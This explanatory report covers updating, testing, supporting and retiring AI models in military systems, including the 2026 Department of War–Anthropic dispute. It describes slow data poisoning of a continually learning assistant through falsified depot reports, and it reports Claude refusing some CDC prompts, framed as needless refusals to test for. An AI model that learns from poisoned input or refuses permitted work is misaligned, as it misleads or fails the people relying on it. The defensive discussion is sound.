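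The argument for delaying an update is that a newer model can be better on average but worse at a task the unit depends on. The policy extends far beyond office work. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) connects it with plans to put commercial language models on both classified and unclassified networks. The strategy measures deployment speed, cycle time, usage and mission impact, but does not require a count of failed updates or rollbacks. Officials judged on those measures have more reason to release an update than to delay it.

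Whether to delay an update for testing depends partly on how quickly a flaw can be detected and the update rolled back. In an invented example, a headquarters makes 100 plans a day, and its old model gets 4% wrong. A new model would probably get 3% wrong, so a 30-day delay for testing would allow 30 avoidable errors. But there is a 10% chance that the new model has a serious flaw that makes 40% of plans wrong, which testing would reveal. If the headquarters releases the model immediately and takes ten days to notice the flaw, it makes 360 extra errors. Immediate release would therefore avoid an expected 0.9 × 30 = 27 errors and add an expected 0.1 × 360 = 36, so waiting is better. If the headquarters could detect the flaw and roll back within five days, the expected extra errors would halve to 18, and immediate release would be better.

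Good monitoring and fast rollback therefore speed up updates more than removing tests does. The calculation assumes that all errors are equally harmful and reversible, but an error that sends a convoy into a minefield can cause severe harm that cannot be undone. The case for speed is also much stronger when a unit retrains a narrow model because the enemy has changed than when it replaces a general model because a newer one is available, but the strategy applies the same principle to both.

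### Tracing a fault that appears late

A rollback removes a bad version, but the fault may return if nobody finds its cause. For agents, the cause can occur thousands of steps before the visible failure. In another AI Forge challenge, DARPA asks how investigators could find such causes without access to a model's internals. It wants tools that continuously monitor behaviour, detect policy-relevant failures and keep verifiable records of the system's interactions.

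Investigators could look for the cause of a mistake by replaying the mission from saved points. Suppose the assistant sends a convoy to the wrong depot at step 4,000. The investigators restart it from the state saved at step 2,000 and give it the same later messages. If it usually makes the same mistake, the cause was probably present by step 2,000, and they try step 1,000 next. If it usually doesn't, they try step 3,000. Halving the interval each time narrows the search to a single step in 12 rounds. Because the model's output varies, each round may need 20 replays, or 240 in all.

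The search assumes that one event caused the failure, such as a misread message at step 1,312. If many small errors built up instead, the failure rate will rise gradually from one saved point to the next, and no single step will explain the failure. The search also requires the exact model version, the agent's memory and every tool response. A contract should require the supplier to preserve all three, because a message log alone is not enough for a replay.

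### Learning in service

The fastest way to update a system is to let it learn from new data as they arrive, which is called continual learning. DARPA considers periodic retraining often too slow for a contested environment. In its AI Forge challenge on the subject, it holds that the operational benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, and asks researchers to make it secure.

DARPA doesn't provide evidence for that position, and the sonar trial suggests that continual learning may be needed in fewer cases than DARPA assumes. If operators can retrain a sound classifier in five minutes, they get most of the speed of continual learning and still have a distinct version to test, approve and restore. Continual learning has a clearer advantage when the link to the ground team is down or conditions change faster than people can label data.

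Continual learning also makes approval much harder, because the 299 trials tested a system that starts to change as soon as it returns to work. An enemy can attack the system through its incoming data for as long as it keeps learning. For example, a compromised depot could report delivery times one minute longer each day. No single report would look suspicious, but after three months the assistant would have learned to allow an extra hour and a half for that route.

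DARPA asks for methods that distinguish harmless change from deliberate manipulation, prevent slow damage, and remove the influence of malicious data without retraining the whole model. The last, called unlearning, would help once the headquarters discovered that the depot's account was compromised. Testers could check whether it worked by comparing the repaired assistant with a copy that never received the false reports.

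Until such methods work reliably, a buyer can restrict what the system may learn. For example, the assistant could update its driving-time estimates within 20% of approved values, while its model, its tools and the officer's limits stay fixed. Testers can try the extremes of the permitted range before release, and an administrator can restore the approved values in seconds.

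## Keeping a system supportable for decades

An administrator can restore an approved version of the planning assistant only while the headquarters still has the model, computers that can run it and permission to use it. Most military equipment will outlast all three, so the original requirement has to provide for replacing them.

### Service life and model life

The US Navy plans about 50 years of service for each Gerald R. Ford-class aircraft carrier. Suppliers support commercial AI models for far less time. According to its retirement notices, Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Opus in January 2026, 22 months after its release, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, after 16 months. The company promises at least 60 days' notice before retiring public models. A government contract can secure longer support, but only if the buyer asks for it.

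Suppose the headquarters installs its assistant in command vehicles with a planned life of 30 years, and suppliers support each model for 18 months:

model generations = 30 × 12 / 18 = 20

This understates the work, because units can't use a model until somebody has tested and approved it. If approval takes six months, each model has only 12 months of approved use left, and the vehicles need 30 approvals over their lifetime. If approval takes 12 months, they need 60, with two always in progress. If it takes 18, the supplier withdraws each model on the day the headquarters may start using it. In general:

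approvals needed = platform life / (support period − approval time)

The formula assumes that approval starts on release day and that a suitable new model is always available. It also helps in negotiations. With a 12-month approval process, either paying for six more months of support or shortening the process by six months cuts the number of approvals from 60 to 30.

### What can lapse, and the price of protection

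The headquarters could lose other things besides the model.

| What can lapse | Contract term or design choice | Price |
|---|---|---|
| The model | A minimum support period, a year's notice of retirement, and a copy of the parameters in escrow | A higher fee, if the supplier agrees at all, and staff who can run the copy |
| The supplier's consent | Permitted uses written into the contract, and service on the old terms for a fixed period during any dispute | Fewer bidders, or limits the buyer would rather not accept |
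| Computing hardware | Spare processors bought before production ends, or software that runs on several kinds | Money tied up in stock, or new tests after each conversion |
| Training data | Delivery of fine-tuning examples, labels and test problems in open formats | Storage, security and a fee for the rights |
| The right to modify | A licence that lets the government and other contractors fine-tune, convert and repair the system | A large fee, or a smaller choice of models |
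| People who understand the system | Written reasons for design decisions, and a yearly rebuild by people new to the system | Several weeks of skilled work a year |

In escrow, a third party holds a copy of the model and releases it under agreed conditions. The deposit should include the software and settings that run the model, because the parameters can't be used without them. The conditions should cover a dispute or a change of owner as well as bankruptcy.

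Spare hardware is easier to price. If the assistant runs on four processors and each has a 5% chance of failing in any year, the headquarters should expect three failures in 15 years. Buying three spares would leave about a 35% chance of running out. Buying six would reduce that to about 3%, but they would cost one and a half times as much as the original processors, and some may deteriorate in storage.

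A supplier is unlikely to hand over its foundation model's training data. The headquarters can more realistically own the fine-tuning examples and test problems. These deserve the most protection because engineers will need them again for each of the 20 generations.

Modification rights are harder to settle. A buyer could own all the rights to an adaptor but none to the model it controls. In US contracts, government purpose rights let the government share software with other contractors for government work, but not for commercial sale. A prospective DICE bidder asked how to meet such requirements when the supplier of a closed model restricts access to its parameters or source code. DARPA only pointed to technical approaches for closed models, which leaves the legal question open.

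The yearly rebuild tests whether the documentation is good enough. If two engineers who have never worked on the assistant can't reinstall it from stored files within a week, the headquarters still depends on people who already know how.

### The dispute between the Department of War and Anthropic

In 2026, a disagreement over permitted uses led the US Department of War to remove a model that still worked. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the background. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the department awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, during talks about a new deployment,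 the department asked for a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

The department held that the president and military leaders, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces use a lawful tool. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, warned in a memo that the company could disable or alter the model during a military operation. He also said that Anthropic had expected the department to call it in real time for permission to exceed a limit, and that an executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Thayer (2026) defends the department's concern in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that operations become uncertain when a mission-critical supplier reserves control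 over lawful military uses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also believed that AI made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law had not anticipated. Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

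On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the department and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Days earlier, he had raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits. He made the formal designations on 3 March under two laws. Two days later, the department's chief information officer gave units 180 days to remove the company's products.

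Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin granted a preliminary injunction, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, then on 27 August decided most of the claims in the company's favour. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and penalised it without due process. She also found that the company did not fit the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which requires an "adversary" who might commit sabotage or subversion. But she stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

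The federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law behind this designation covers "any person" who may "manipulate" a product, and that the majority held that no bad motive is required. Training a model to refuse certain tasks could therefore count as manipulation. The majority also concluded that the contract dispute, not Anthropic's advocacy, had caused the ban. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the government could now designate any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked.

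ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with the California conclusions. Both rulings therefore stand. The department can exclude Claude from its systems and from contractors' defence work, but the wider restrictions remain set aside (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*).

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree.

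The same day, Michael said on CNBC that the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which goes beyond the two limits in the California record. Asked whether the department still used Claude at all, he said it did not use it for "war activities", supply-chain work or the things Anthropic refuses to do. That is narrower than the department's October statement that it had stopped using the company's products.

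### Who controlled the model

The department had technical control of the copies of Claude it was running. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, alter or shut down a deployed model. The company could not see the department's prompts, and it could enforce its usage terms only through the contract. By the time of the ruling, the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access deployed models.

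Anthropic controlled how it trained the next version. The appeals court's majority relied on this in accepting that the department could reasonably fear a design that blocked work the department considered authorised. An army that replaces its model 20 times gives suppliers 20 chances to change what the model will refuse, on purpose or by accident. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention simply because the agency was using the commercial version instead of the government one. The headquarters should therefore repeat its tests with every generation, checking both for needless refusals and for the refusals it wants.

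A clause that settles what happens if talks over new terms fail would be more useful than one that stops the supplier from changing its terms. It could, for example, provide 12 months of service on the old terms, with no new restrictions and paid help with the transition. A ban on changes by the supplier would not have prevented the dispute, because the department was the one that wanted new terms, as most buyers will at some point over 30 years.

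The buyer's own government can also end the supply. A headquarters that was satisfied with Claude's limits would still have had to remove it. The National Law Review warns that under the appeals court's reading, a supplier could be a supply chain risk merely because it can cut off service for non-payment or push software updates. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* covers a brief from 17 former officials who fear that the ruling will discourage developers from building safeguards. Suppliers may charge more for a contract that carries this risk, but how they will respond is still unknown.

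### How long the replacement took

Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that, before the ban, an official admitted the military would struggle to replace Claude quickly because other companies were "just behind" in specialised government uses. Once the ban began, estimates of how hard it would be to replace Claude differed widely. A source close to Palantir, which runs the Pentagon's Maven intelligence and targeting platform, told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that it was "simple to swap out the models". But Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) quotes a contractor, Joe Saunders, as saying that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

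The department announced on 5 October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, 220 days after the president's order and more than a month after the six-month deadline. It first needed new suppliers, because in February Claude was the only leading model on its classified networks. Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*, reported that the department signed agreements with seven other companies on 1 May, nine weeks after the order.

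Accounts differ on how far the department had moved away from Claude. Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). But several people told the BBC that the department was still using Claude in late September, and that Claude was embedded in Maven (*Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, carried by MyJoyOnline).

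Removal took 220 days, but that figure does not measure how long it took to restore the same performance. Air Force Times reported in March that some staff had gone back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel, and that developers stood to lose agents they had built. One contractor complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers to the same query. But Michael said Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Neither side has published a comparison on the same tasks. Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake whatever the merits of the dispute.

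### Closed models, open weights and several suppliers

The case also complicates the choice between open-weight and closed models. Claude was closed in that the department could not alter its parameters, but the supplier had no access to the deployed copies. The table therefore lists this as a separate arrangement.

| Arrangement | If the supplier withdraws | What the buyer can change | Main cost |
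|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model on the supplier's service | Service ends after the notice period | Instructions, memory and tools | Replacement on the supplier's timetable |
| Closed model installed on computers the supplier cannot reach | The copy still works, but the right to use it may end | The same, plus the date of each update | Hosting and a special contract |
| Open-weight model held by the government | The copy still works, if the licence allows the use | Almost everything, including parameters and activations | The government maintains and secures an ageing model |
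| Several suppliers behind one interface | Work moves to another model | Only what every model supports | Separate tuning and testing for each model |

Holding an open-weight model gives the best protection against withdrawal. The headquarters could keep one version for ten years and need only three generations over the vehicles' life. But it would also keep that version's weaknesses, and an enemy with the same parameters would have ten years to study them. Some open-weight licences also restrict use, so lawyers need to read them before development starts.

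Using several suppliers protects against the loss of any one. Suppose each supplier has a 3% chance of withdrawing in any year. Over 30 years, a headquarters with one supplier has a 60% chance of losing it at least once. With two suppliers, and a year to replace one that leaves, the chance of losing both in the same year is under 3% over the 30 years. This assumes they withdraw independently, but a new law or the failure of a cloud company that hosts both could remove them at once.

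A sensible compromise for the headquarters would be to use the best available closed model for daily planning and keep an open-weight model as a fallback. The fallback could produce simpler plans, as long as it passed the same tests on stopping and forbidden routes. This would require a second set of prompts and tests, as well as extra computers that would be idle most of the time.

DARPA's DICE programme gives some support to mixing models. DARPA wants the local adaptor to work with any supplier's model and will count this as a strength when it evaluates proposals. It also expects to use older closed versions heavily, because the programme aims to support a mixture of models. An army with equipment of different ages would have a similar mixture. But DARPA is interested in whether different agents can cooperate, which doesn't show that one can replace another.

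Using older closed versions also exposes the programme to the risk that a model will be retired partway through. If a model has 18 months of support and is already a year old when DICE starts, it will be retired before the nine-month first phase ends. The test organisation could not then repeat its own early experiments. DARPA could avoid this by arranging extended access, or by using open-weight models for any result it wants to compare across all 36 months.

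### Whether a common interface makes models interchangeable

A common interface standardises how software sends requests to a model and receives answers, so with a good one, engineers might connect a new model in an afternoon. The two views of replacing Claude are compatible because a model can be easy to install even when the work built around it is hard to redo. Air Force Times reported that Maven's prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and that Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software.

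Prompts transfer unpredictably between models. In the triage experiment by Hu, Ray and colleagues, instructions that steered one model barely affected another. If the headquarters has 40 automated workflows and each has a 95% chance of still working after a change of model, there is only a 13% chance that all of them will. On average two will need repair, and finding them will require testing all 40.

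Steering vectors are specific to one model, and a shared interface may rule them out, because a method that has to work with every supplier can't depend on access to activations. With a shared interface, the buyer is free to replace the model but gives up the extra control that an open-weight model allows.

Replacing a model can make a confidence threshold fail without any visible error. For example, an assistant might refer a plan to the officer when its confidence falls below 90%. When the old model gave a confidence of 90%, it was right about 90% of the time. The new model gives 95% for plans that are right only 80% of the time. The interface passes the number along correctly, but the referrals stop, and the officer may take this as a sign that the new model is better.

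The headquarters also has to repeat most of its tests on the new model. Evidence about parts outside the model, such as the program that blocks the forbidden bridge, largely still applies, so a model is easier to replace when the system relies more on those parts and less on the model.

A buyer can measure interchangeability with a yearly drill. The headquarters would withdraw the main model without warning the developers, switch to the reserve, and measure how long the system takes to pass the agreed tests. The contract might allow five working days, require the stop and route tests in full, and let the share of acceptable plans fall by no more than five percentage points. DICE's test organisation could provide better evidence by running the same adaptor on models that the research team had never tuned it for. When a bidder asked whether one supplier would be enough in the first phase, DARPA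 did not say, so a buyer should check which models any future result covers.

### Removing a model that other systems use

When a model is retired, the headquarters first has to decide what to keep. Two years later, an investigator may need to know why the assistant sent a convoy down a certain road. With an open-weight model, the headquarters can store the parameters, the software and one machine that can run them. A closed model may no longer be available after retirement, so investigators should finish any replays before then. The permanent record should then include the prompts, outputs, tool responses, version numbers and approvals.

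The headquarters also has to decide what to destroy. A fine-tuned model can sometimes reproduce parts of its training examples, so it should be protected or erased as carefully as the data. The contract should require the supplier to delete operational data from its logs and backups, although the buyer will find this hard to verify. Administrators also have to cancel the agent's accounts and access keys, which an attacker could otherwise use once no one is monitoring them. The headquarters should check the old assistant's memory before transferring it to the new one, because a note about a closed bridge, for example, may be years out of date.

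A removal order should specify whether it covers what the model produced. Developers across the Pentagon used Claude Code to write software, and that software may remain after the tool is removed. Removing it all would be expensive and often pointless, since testers can examine ordinary code without the model that wrote it. But the headquarters should record which code and training examples came from the retired model, in case someone later finds a fault in the model.

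The hardest part is finding the other systems that rely on the model. The assistant's driving times might feed a repair schedule, which feeds an ammunition forecast run by another unit. In the Anthropic case, officials had to look for such links after the decision. On 2 March, three days after the president's order, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services received instructions to "understand dependencies", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The appeals court accepted the delay and expense of reviewing Claude's uses system by system as a reason for the defence department to stop using it entirely. A buyer who keeps an up-to-date register of every connection could choose either a system-by-system review or a complete break.

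Even a good register will miss some connections, so the headquarters should switch the model off for short trials before removing it. An hour's interruption will reveal systems that use it constantly. A one-day trial has about a one in 30 chance of catching a report that runs once a month, and it will probably miss a tool that units use only in their annual exercise. Administrators should therefore search at least a year of access logs, contact the owner of every system they find, and keep the old model ready to restart until each owner has completed a full cycle of work without it.
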